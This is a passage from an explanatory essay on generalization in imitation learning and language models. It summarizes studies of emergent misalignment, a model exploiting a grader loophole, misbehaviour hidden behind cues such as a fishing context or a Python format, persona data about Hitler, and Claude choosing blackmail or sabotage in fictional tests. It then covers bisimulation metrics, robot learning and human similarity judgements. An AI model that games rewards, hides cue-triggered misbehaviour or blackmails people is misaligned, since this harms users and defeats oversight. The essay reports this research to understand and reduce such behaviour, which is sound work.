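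In a separate experiment, Qwen learned to solve programming problems through reinforcement learning. The grader had a loophole that let the model write its own test function and receive full reward if that function ran without an error. After ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole in 42% to 55% of answers across four test prompts, one of which told it not to. With a version of the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% on every prompt. Accuracy was about 43% to 45% with or without the penalty.

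The hierarchy does not fully explain this result. It predicts that a behaviour will persist under its training prompt, but reward hacking disappeared under that prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model try the exploit too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. If so, the penalty prevented the behaviour instead of confining it to the training prompt, and it might be less effective against an exploit that appears in the demonstrations.

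### Predicting the spread from one topic to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varied the topic instead of the system prompt. They trained five models, from 7 to 14 billion parameters in size, to give unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other topics such as cooking and home repairs. They also trained models to be sycophantic about law or medicine. For each pair of topics, they compared how often the behaviour appeared in the training topic, p, with how often it appeared in the new one, p′. The two rates approximately followed a straight line after a change of scale:

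Φ⁻¹(p′) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%, and it stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The slope β and intercept α depend on the pair of topics.

When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the results from the five models, this line explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs in their main analysis, and 97% for medicine and home repairs. Training for longer, changing the learning rate or penalizing large weights mostly moved a model along the line. These measures reduced misbehaviour in the new topic mainly by making the model learn less in the training topic.

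A harder test is to predict a model that was left out when fitting the line. In this test, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy, with a typical error of about ten percentage points for both. In 7 of 50 tests with unsafe advice, the line did worse than using the left-out model's own average. A developer could use the line for a rough forecast but would still need to test the new model.

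The choice of which layers to train did change the slope. For medicine and home repairs, β was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained in either way gives unsafe advice on home repairs 30% of the time when its rate on medicine is 50%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, α must be Φ⁻¹(0.3), or −0.52. If further training raises the medical rate to 90%, for which the probit is 1.28, the predictions for home repairs are:

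- First three layers: Φ(−0.52 + 0.63 × 1.28) = 61%
- Last three layers: Φ(−0.52 + 0.37 × 1.28) = 48%

Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a rate. At a medical rate of 10%, the same lines would give 9% and 16%, so a shallower slope is not always safer. The real intercepts may also differ. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared runs with nearly the same rate in the training topic. Where that rate was at least 50%, training the last layers gave a lower rate in the new topic in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. Across all comparisons, most of them at lower rates, the median difference was 2 points.

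Sycophancy was an exception, appearing about as often in new topics as in the training topic regardless of which layers were trained. This may be because agreeing with a user is much the same in law as in finance, whereas giving dangerous advice about medicine requires different knowledge from giving dangerous advice about wiring.

Most of the unsafe advice was milder than the answers that made emergent misalignment famous. Mukherjee and colleagues had the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs judged twice, first under their own instructions and then under the stricter instructions of Betley and colleagues. Under the first set, 25.4% were unsafe, and under the second, 4.3% were misaligned. The slopes were similar under both, so the pattern of spread seems to depend less on the judging instructions than the rates do.

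### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Average rates on ordinary questions can miss behaviour that depends on a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. These answers went beyond poisonous recipes, so the behaviour had spread widely within contexts related to the sea.

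Topic mattered again when the bad behaviour in the training data depended on it. If every example is bad, no feature of the prompt separates good behaviour from bad, so training does little to tie the bad behaviour to a topic. But if only the fish recipes are bad, the model cannot fit the data without taking fish into account. Similarly, giving pigeons food with a tone and none in silence brought their pecking under the tone's control.

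The format of an answer can also cue misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the standard questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the instruction. Without it, the rate stayed below 0.4% even at 90% insecure code, so a developer who asked only the standard questions would have thought the model safe.

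Adding good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. When the model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, its rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, which was far below the rates from mixed training but still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

Developers also use inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt during training accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

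Training the inoculated models under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" largely removed the Hitler answers in nine of ten runs when there was no system prompt. Restoring the training prompt brought them back almost every time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of its words, also brought them back quite often. The similarity measure here weighted wording more than meaning. Results varied widely between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, the answers returned only under prompts very close to it.

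### Teaching the reasons for an action

Good behaviour can also generalize too little beyond its training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from choosing blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. In these tests, the AI has a strong goal and an opportunity to achieve it unethically. Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities 22% of the time.

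Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%, although these scenarios closely resembled the test. When the assistant's answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

Another dataset produced the same result with 3 million tokens, although its situations looked much less like the test. Its users face ethical dilemmas and ask the assistant for advice, so the assistant has no opportunity to do anything drastic. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour than the models trained on test-like scenarios. If the surface similarity of situations determined how far the effects of training spread, the advice should have helped less.

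The answers seem to have mattered more than the situations. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misalignment rate after training was 19%, almost as high as without this training.

A written reason can reduce the ambiguity of a demonstration. If the person who lifts the red mug by its handle adds "because it has a handle", a policy based on colour no longer accounts for everything the demonstrator did. For a language model, the explanation is part of the answer it imitates, so training directly rewards the model for producing it. The model may then apply the reason as a rule, as some people did in the peak-shift experiments, and may extend it to cases that look quite different.

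The experiments do not fully isolate the effect of reasons. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may also make it more careful or change its tone, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work. A cleaner test would compare relevant reasons with equally thoughtful but irrelevant ones, while keeping the situation, action and answer length fixed.

They did find that the character the model takes itself to be playing affects its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the fictional tests when the AI in the story was not named Claude. They suggest that the model then relied less on its safety training and more on how AIs behave in stories in its training data. Consistent with this, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in another experiment, although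 the stories were not about blackmail.

### Whether "persona" is an explanation

A malicious persona can explain why fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misbehave in many other situations, but only if the persona can be measured before the behaviour spreads, or if it predicts something that a plain measure of similarity between situations does not. If the only evidence for the persona is the widespread misbehaviour itself, the word just renames what needs explaining, which is the complaint Goodman made about "similar".

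Zhao and colleagues meet the first condition because they measured persona distance before fine-tuning. However, a persona vector is an average of the model's activations after a given prompt, so it would reflect differences in writing style or format as readily as differences in character. Their system prompts even include a string of gibberish, which also has a persona vector. The distance therefore measures similarity between contexts, and calling it a persona distance is an interpretation.

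Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that much of the similarity structure exists before the model is trained on the bad examples. The result does not require the activations to represent a character.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue more directly for character as a cause. They took questions about health, careers and cars, and trained models either on answers written in an evil character or on merely incorrect advice. The evil answers led to far more misalignment on other questions and left general knowledge almost intact, while the incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment and lowered scores on a knowledge test. This makes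 it unlikely that misalignment is just damaged knowledge. But the evil answers were openly malicious and the test measured malice, so a model that only carried over features of its training answers would show the same difference.

The distance to the default persona also cannot fully explain how far a behaviour spreads. After Zhao and colleagues matched the mentor to the default, the distance was 0.0014 for all three behaviours. Reward hacking then spread completely, with a narrowness of −0.1, while goblins stayed largely confined, with a narrowness of 51.3. The spread therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the contexts. The kernel K allows for this because it measures how training on one output changes another, so two contexts can be close for one behaviour and far apart for another.

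If personas make behaviours spread together, they seem to do so only at some points in training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used insecure code to fine-tune snapshots of the same model from different points in its pre-training. Some snapshots became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as pre-training went on. In another test, they gave a model about 100 facts about a historical figure and asked it further questions about that person. Its accuracy on the harder questions about Hitler swung between 20% and 95% from one snapshot to the next, although it could name him about 90% of the time throughout.

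The best reason to keep the idea is its claim that the default persona has a special role. On an ordinary similarity account, a behaviour spreads from one prompt to another according to the distance between them. Zhao and colleagues say that it spreads according to the distance from the training prompt to the default, and their penalty does reduce a behaviour under many prompts by holding the model's responses in place under only one. But the default may lie near the middle of the prompts they tested. A training prompt close to it would then be fairly close to all the others, and the correlations would appear without any hierarchy. The finding about the reply's opening tokens has a similar weakness, because a change at tokens common to all prompts would spread whether or not those tokens carried a persona.

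Zhao and colleagues' grid of training and test prompts could help separate the two accounts. For each pair, a researcher could predict the spread from the distance between the two prompts, then check whether adding the training prompt's distance from the default improves the prediction. They could also apply the penalty under a different prompt, such as the amnesiac one. If that confined goblins and reward hacking just as well, the default would have no special role, and "persona" would mostly be a name for contexts that the model treats alike.

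## Calling situations similar when they need the same behaviour

An agent could treat two situations as similar if the right behaviour is the same in both, now and later. By this standard, the blue mug is similar to the red mug because the robot should lift both by the handle. Colour matters only when it changes what the robot should do, as it did when the blue crockery had wet glue on its handles.

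### From groups of states to distances

State aggregation is the simplest version of this standard. It sorts situations, or states, into groups and makes the same prediction for every member of a group. Bisimulation is a strict rule for forming the groups, which puts two states together if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. Because the rule refers to the groups themselves, it also separates two states if the same actions would eventually earn different rewards from them, however far in the future.

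Grouping is all or nothing, so a tiny difference in reward separates two states as completely as a huge one. In 2004 Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the groups with a distance:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γW(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later differences count less. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance between the two next states. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, a computer starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances barely change. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026)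 uses this distance as a starting point for comparing the behaviour of language-model agents.

For generalization, a distance is useful if whatever the agent has to predict changes little between nearby states. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, worked out which quantities vary smoothly under which distances. In their results, the value of a state or action is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect after it:

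| Distance | What varies smoothly |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation | The value of each action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| Lax bisimulation, which can match an action in one state with a different action in the other | The best achievable value of the state, but not the value of each action |
| Bisimulation under one fixed policy | The value of each action under that policy |
| Largest difference in action values over all policies | The value of each action under every policy |
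| Grouping states with roughly equal values | Nothing, in general |

Lax bisimulation would treat a kitchen and its mirror image as identical. Their values are the same, but a robot that copied "reach left" from one to the other would reach the wrong way. In tests on 100 randomly generated environments, Le Lan and colleagues estimated unknown values from the nearest known state. Lax bisimulation predicted state values well but failed to predict action values. Ordinary bisimulation was too strict, because it separates two states whenever some sequence of actions would distinguish them, even one that no sensible agent would try. The computation it requires also grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states.

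An imitator has to predict the right action, but under none of these distances does the right action change smoothly from state to state. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if the states form a continuum under a distance and the agent chooses from separate actions, a policy that picks one action per state is smooth only if it picks the same action everywhere. Somewhere between mugs and bowls, the right action switches from grasping the handle to grasping the rim, so a distance suited to imitation should have a gap between the states on either side of that switch.

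### The policy similarity metric

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, created such a gap by comparing actions instead of rewards. Their policy similarity metric is:

d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γW(P*(x), P*(y))

Here π* is the best policy, D is the difference between the best actions in the two states, and P*(x) gives the probabilities of the states that follow x if the agent acts optimally. The second term is never negative, so the distance between two states is always at least D.

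Suppose a robot has to roll down a corridor and turn through a door. In a red corridor the door is beside the third cell, so the right actions are forward, forward, turn. In a blue corridor it is beside the second cell, so they are forward, turn. After turning, the robot waits. Let D be 0 for the same action and 1 for different ones, and let γ be 0.5. The distances then follow by working backwards from the doors:

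1. Red 3 and blue 2 both call for a turn and then waiting, so their distance is 0.
2. Red 2 and blue 1 both call for moving forward, which leads to the pair in step 1. Their distance is also 0.
3. Red 2 and blue 2 call for different actions, which adds 1. One step later the robot should turn in the red corridor but wait in the blue one, which adds 0.5 × 1. Their distance is 1.5.
4. Red 1 and blue 1 both call for moving forward, but this leads to the pair in step 3. Their distance is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

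The last two columns of the table show a version of bisimulation that also follows only the best actions but compares their rewards. The values are based on an assumed reward of 1 point in the red corridor and 4 in the blue one for each right action before the robot starts waiting.

| Red cell and its right action | Policy distance to blue 1 (forward) | Policy distance to blue 2 (turn) | Reward distance to blue 1 | Reward distance to blue 2 |
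|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1, forward | 0.75 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| Red 2, forward | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Red 3, turn | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The policy similarity metric matches cells by their distance from the door and ignores wall colour. Under the reward distance, every red cell is closest to blue 2, so a robot that knew only the blue corridor would turn into the wall as soon as it entered the red one.

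### What the transfer bound guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound for an agent that finds the nearest known state at every step and takes the action that is best there. If the agent starts in a new state y whose nearest known state is x, then:

E[Σₜ γᵗTVₜ] ≤ d*(x, y)(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

TVₜ measures the mismatch between the copied action and the best one at step t. It is 0 if the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action.

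If the distance is 0, the agent acts perfectly from then on. A robot that knows the red corridor has this guarantee for the blue one, because both blue cells have an exact match. If the robot knows the blue corridor instead, red 1 is 0.75 from its nearest match, so the bound is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. The discounted mismatch cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 2, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the robot would choose correctly in all three red cells.

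The bound is informative only if d* is below 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, which is more realistic for a long task, even a single step at which the right actions differ must be at least 69 steps away for this to hold. The bound also weights every mismatch equally, whether it makes the robot bump into a wall or roll down a staircase.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, bound the lost reward instead, using a form of bisimulation that compares states in two environments. If the copied policy is optimal in the old environment and the agent matches states and actions as well as possible, the agent loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance from any new state to its nearest old one. Lost reward is closer to what a user cares about, but the bound can be very loose when two environments need the same actions and give different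 rewards, as the corridors do.

### The jumping experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested their metric on a simple video game in which a block moves to the right and has to jump at exactly the right distance from an obstacle. The game has 286 versions, one for each combination of 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights. The agent learned by imitation from perfect runs in 18 of them. Each run has one jump, so the agent saw only 18 examples of jumping.

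They added a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart. It pulled each state's embedding towards that of its nearest match in another version of the game, as measured by the policy similarity metric. The table gives the percentage of the 268 unseen versions that the agents solved. The training versions were spread widely over the range, bunched in a narrow part of it, or chosen at random. Some agents also trained on images passed through random filters, which change colours and textures.

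| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random filters | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random filters and reward-based bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random filters and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Bisimulation made the filtered agents worse because the agent earned a point at every step, so bisimulation treated states equally far from the start as similar. Such states need different actions when the obstacles are in different places. Policy similarity instead matched states equally far from the obstacle.

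The way of building the embedding mattered as much as the metric. The bisimulation result in the table comes from fitting the distances between embeddings directly to the metric. Using the contrastive loss instead lowered bisimulation's result on the widely spread versions from 41.4% to 23.1%. Policy similarity did better with the contrastive loss, reaching 87.0% compared with 17.5% for direct fitting. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss enforces a metric more effectively, which helps only if the metric is right.

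### The right behaviour is what the imitator lacks

The main objection to this standard is that it is circular. Matching blue 1 to red 2 requires knowing that the robot should turn one cell later in the blue corridor, and a robot that knew this would not need to copy anything. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their nearest-neighbour scheme is impractical for this reason. The problem is worse for an imitator than for an agent that learns from reward, which can try actions in the new corridor and observe the rewards.

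One reply is to compute the metric only between training situations, where the right actions are known, and train a network to reproduce it from images. The network can then embed a new image even if the right action is unknown, as it did in the jumping game. But the distances between training situations don't determine where the network puts the new image. They require only that the red mug and the blue bowl be embedded apart, and the network can do this by colour as well as by shape. The transfer bound doesn't help, because it assumes exact distances to the new states.

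Still, the metric extracts more information from the same demonstrations than cloning does. The cloning loss treats every frame before the jump the same way because the correct action is always "move right". The metric distinguishes a frame five steps before the jump from one six steps before it, and links each to its counterparts in other versions. The network therefore learns something about every earlier frame from the 18 jumps. The metric mostly helped in versions close to the training ones. When the training versions were bunched together, the agent succeeded only near them.

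### Using the demonstrator's later behaviour

An engineer who doesn't know the best policy can compare what demonstrators went on to do in each situation. This can work even if the demonstrators make mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues computed their metric from a policy that took the wrong action up to 40% of the time, the embeddings remained almost as useful, although the agent still imitated perfect runs.

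In robotics, *CLASS* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained an image network to give similar embeddings to recorded images followed by similar actions. To measure that similarity, it compared the 16 actions after each image using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time to find their best alignment, so a slow reach can match a fast one. Comparing longer sequences, up to 16 actions, worked better than comparing shorter ones, which supports the "and later" in the standard.

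With a fixed camera, diffusion policies that started from this network fitted a simulated square nut over a peg 95% of the time, compared with 91% for those that started from a general-purpose image network. When the camera moved during the demonstrations and tests, the success rates were 68% and 21%. A real robot hung up a mug in 13 of 20 attempts with the new network and in none with the general-purpose one. Performance dropped sharply when the camera stood outside the region used in training, so here too the learned similarity did not extend far beyond the training conditions.

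The robot sometimes missed the mug and carried on to the rack with an empty gripper. Expert demonstrators rarely miss, so in the recordings a closed gripper beside the mug is almost always followed by a move to the rack. Training on later behaviour therefore does little to make the network represent whether the gripper holds anything.

Similar actions are not always the best training signal. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that a pretrained model's embeddings of robot recordings clustered by the appearance of the scene. They added a contrastive loss to a large robot model and tried several definitions of similarity on 24 simulated kitchen tasks:

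| Added loss | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 65.7% |
| Contrastive loss without graded similarity | 67.3% |
| Similarity of the next action | 66.8% |
| Similarity of the next sequence of actions | 66.7% |
| Similarity of the robot's current pose | 69.7% |

Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest that actions were a poor guide because the model was already learning to predict them, and because several different actions can be right in the same situation. The second problem affects any attempt to judge similarity by behaviour. If one demonstrator pushes a block round an obstacle on the left and another on the right, comparing their actions makes two nearly identical situations look far apart. The policy similarity metric avoids this only if there is a single best policy. The robot's pose doesn't have this ambiguity, and a robot can measure it anywhere without knowing what to do next. But pose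 is only a proxy for the right behaviour, since an arm can be in the same position above a mug and above a bowl, which may need different actions.

Later behaviour can also show which situations match across different bodies. *EgoBridge* (2025) uses time warping to pair human and robot recordings with similar movements. Comparing the movements moment by moment, without time warping, often paired the wrong steps of a laundry task. *AtomEgo* (2026) uses a similar method but notes that only a small fraction of its data has a meaningful match between human and robot, so it pairs only recordings of the same task. *BATCH* (2026) matches human and robot recordings by the distance between learned embeddings of their images. This avoids comparing actions, but the matches are only as good as the embedding.

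### Using structure that environments share

A third way to avoid the circularity is to rely on what stays the same between environments. The distance from Tao and colleagues requires only the rewards and the effects of actions in the new environment, not the best policy there. But an agent that knew all of those rewards and effects could work out the best policy by planning, so it would hardly need demonstrations.

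Assuming that some features never matter takes less knowledge. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) consider environments in which each observation combines a relevant state with a distraction, such as a background video, that changes on its own and never affects the reward. Exact bisimulation then assigns distance zero to observations that differ only in the distraction, but the approximations that networks learn are not guaranteed to do so.

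Luo and colleagues tested five methods of learning such distances on 34 simulated control tasks. On six of the tasks, they also trained a separate encoder on the distance alone, and found that this training did little to help it ignore distractions. A simpler method, which learns to predict rewards and its own next embedding, performed about as well as the best of the five on these tasks once its embeddings were normalized. These agents learned from reward, and their distances compared rewards, so the results aren't direct evidence against comparing actions. But they suggest that some of the success of similarity-based methods comes from other parts of their training.

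Engineers can also build in the assumption by altering the training images, as Kim and colleagues did to train an encoder to ignore backgrounds and lighting. The random filters in the jumping game similarly teach the agent that colour is irrelevant. Agarwal and colleagues then changed the game so that the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Random filters now made the agent worse at unseen red obstacles, because it could no longer tell the two kinds apart. Policy similarity improved its performance, because the demonstrations showed that the colours needed different actions. With this metric, engineers therefore don't need to specify which features matter, but the demonstrations must show the effect of those features.

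### The same action for different reasons

A robot should pick up a bowl by the rim because it has no handle. It should also pick up a mug by the rim if the glue on the mug's handle is still wet, because the handle would come off. If the robot only has to lift each of them onto a shelf with the same movements, the policy similarity metric assigns the two a distance of zero, and a network trained on the metric will learn to embed them together. Once the glue dries, the robot should pick up the mug by its handle and the bowl still by its rim, but by then the network may have discarded the features it needs to tell them apart.

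Bisimulation would treat the mug and the bowl as different, provided that breaking the mug lowers the reward, because it compares the results of bad actions as well as good ones. Closing the gripper where a handle would be does nothing to the bowl but breaks the mug. This sensitivity to bad actions made bisimulation generalize poorly, but it is useful here. The policy similarity metric misses the difference because it compares only the best course of action, in which the handle never comes off.

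Looking at what happens after an action can sometimes reveal the reason for it. Suppose a language model learns from a pharmacist's conversations. The pharmacist refuses to recommend a dose to one customer because the child's weight is unknown, and to another because the drug would react with a medicine the child already takes. If the conversations continue, the first customer may supply the weight and get an answer, which distinguishes the two situations. If every recording ends with "I can't recommend a dose", the situations look the same, unless the pharmacist also gives the reason, because then the two refusals are different actions.

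## Using human judgements of similarity as the standard

Under this second standard, two situations are similar if the people the agent copies would judge them similar. To a person, a mug with wet glue on its handle is still a mug, so an imitator that grouped situations as people do would not confuse it with a bowl.

The main argument for this standard is that demonstrators count on the learner to see what matters. Someone who shows a robot how to lift a red mug may not repeat the lesson with a blue one, because the colour obviously makes no difference. Demonstrations therefore have gaps wherever the teacher took something for granted, and a learner that shares the teacher's sense of similarity will fill those gaps as the teacher expected. People can also judge whether two situations are alike without working out the best action in either, which avoids the circularity of the same-behaviour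 standard.

### Collecting the judgements

The most direct method is to ask people to rate the similarity of pairs. Peterson and Griffiths had at least ten people rate every pair in sets of 120 photographs. Each set has 7,140 pairs, so it needs at least 71,400 ratings. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of photographs.

In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one that fits least well with the others. Nobody has to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. The largest collection, part of a project called THINGS, has 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. That is less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, but a model can fill in the rest by giving each picture an embedding that accounts for the choices. It usually assumes that people put pictures a and b together with probability:

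P(a, b) = e^(S_ab) / (e^(S_ab) + e^(S_ac) + e^(S_bc))

S_ab is the similarity between the embeddings of a and b. If the similarity is 2 for the red mug and the blue mug, 1 for the blue mug and the blue bowl, and 0 for the red mug and the blue bowl, people should pair the two mugs 67% of the time and the two blue objects 24% of the time.

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, applied the same idea to movements. One day a household robot should carry a favourite mug low over the table in case it slips, and another day it should stay high to avoid the plates. The preferred path changes, but height above the table matters on both days. People may struggle to list such features, so Bobu and colleagues showed them three paths of a robot arm and asked which two were most alike. They then trained a network to minimize:

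L = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α)

A and P are the two paths the person chose, N is the third, d is the squared distance between embeddings, and α is a margin. The loss is zero when d(A, N) exceeds d(A, P) by at least α. A second term swaps the roles of A and P.

In simulation, 100 answers were too few to help with the robot arm. With 1,000, the embedding was better for learning preferences than one trained on the same number of preference questions. Ten real people then gave 100 answers each in a simpler version where only distance from the table and from a laptop mattered. The resulting embedding predicted those two features about twice as well as an untrained network did, but the benefit for learning preferences was much smaller than in simulation. Some people judged the same paths differently when they changed the viewing angle, and some struggled to weigh one feature against the other.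 Bobu and colleagues leave the use of such embeddings in policies to future work.

Researchers can also ask people what they look for. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged how human-like a robot's handwriting movements were, then rated from 1 to 5 how much each feature had influenced them. Position averaged 3.71, the order of the movements 3.57, force 3.52 and speed 2.81. If people weigh these features in a similar way when they compare movements, an imitator should treat fast and slow versions of a stroke as nearly the same. But people may be wrong about what influenced them, which is a reason to infer the weights from their choices instead.

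### How close vision networks already come

An engineer may not need to collect similarity judgements if ordinary training already produces a human-like similarity measure. Carstensen, Favila and Frankland (2025) tested this in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization*, using 24 vision models and people's similarity ratings of six sets of 120 images (animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set). For every pair of images, they compared the average human rating with the distance between each model's embeddings of the two images.

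People's similarity ratings fell with embedding distance along the kind of curve Shepard's law predicts. A Gaussian explained 85% of the variation, an exponential 82% and a straight line 68%. Carstensen and colleagues also used multidimensional scaling to recover a psychological space from the ratings. Embedding distances explained 87% of the variation in distances in that space, whereas raw pixel differences explained 8%. Most of the models had learned only to classify images, match them to captions or find patterns in them without labels. The one family trained to predict human similarity judgements did no better than the rest.

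The 87% describes the overall trend, not the accuracy for individual pairs. Carstensen and colleagues first sorted the pairs into 100 groups by embedding distance and averaged within each group, which removes most of the scatter. A robot comparing one mug with one demonstration gets no such averaging. On the other hand, they took every embedding from the model's last hidden layer, which may not be the most human-like. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that the middle layers of transformers trained on images with text best matched human judgements of shapes.

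All the models placed the embeddings too far apart for the pairs that people found most alike, such as two photographs of giraffes. Some of this error would appear with any imperfect predictor, because Carstensen and colleagues grouped the errors by human rating, and imperfect predictions are on average too low for the highest ratings. The error may also come from differences in how people and models process low-level detail, which is much of what distinguishes two pictures of the same kind of animal. *MAME*, a 2026 comparison of human vision with neural networks, found that the two agreed well on high-level image features but not in low-level processing.

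Whatever the cause, the error affects the cases where an imitator should be most confident. Suppose a robot sees a familiar mug from a new angle. People would put the new view at distance 0.2 from the original demonstration, but the network puts it at 0.8. A demonstration with a different grasp lies at distance 1 by both measures. If weights decay exponentially with distance, the right grasp's share of the total weight falls from 69% to 55%. If the error were a little larger, a nearest-neighbour policy would copy the wrong demonstration. The engineer would then have to record the mug from many angles to teach the robot that the same grasp still applies, which a person would assume.

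Networks also weight dimensions differently from people. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, derived 68 dimensions from the THINGS choices and 70 from the choices of VGG-16, an older image classifier, on the same task. Two raters judged whether each dimension concerned appearance, such as "round" or "green", or meaning, such as "related to food". Meaning dominated the human dimensions, while appearance or a mixture of the two dominated those of VGG-16 and, to varying degrees, four other networks. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat because of the background and texture.

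### Training networks towards human similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to correct this. Training a large network directly on THINGS works badly, because the network overfits the small set of pictures and forgets much of what it knew. They therefore worked in three steps:

1. They kept a strong vision model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it to predict human odd-one-out choices, including how divided people were. A penalty kept the layer from disturbing which pictures were close neighbours.
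2. They used this model as a stand-in for people and had it judge ten million triplets drawn from about a million other images. Each triplet had two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. They fine-tuned other networks to reproduce those judgements, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

To test the results, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows how often the networks picked the same image as the majority, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would give 33%.

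| Images in the triplet | Networks before | Networks after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Testing the border of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The gains were largest for very different categories. In one network, pictures of lizards had been close to pictures of plants with similar colours and textures, and retraining moved them towards pictures of other animals. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better networks that had not been retrained, so learning from text had not closed those models' gap with human judgements. The retrained networks were also less certain about triplets that people took longer to answer.

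Human-like similarity also helped with other tasks. When networks learned each category from one labelled image, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also rose when the training and test images showed different subtypes of the same category, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. Learning from one image is close to what a robot must do with one demonstration. But these networks only labelled pictures, and a label such as "mug" does not depend on where the handle is pointing. A policy trained on top of them might need the details that people ignore when choosing the odd one out.

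Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar weakness, because predicting the next word mainly trains them to choose between likely words and teaches them little about how distant concepts relate. Human similarity judgements could help here, since few people would group requests for code with the unrelated questions that emergent misalignment spread to.

### Judgements that depend on direction and context

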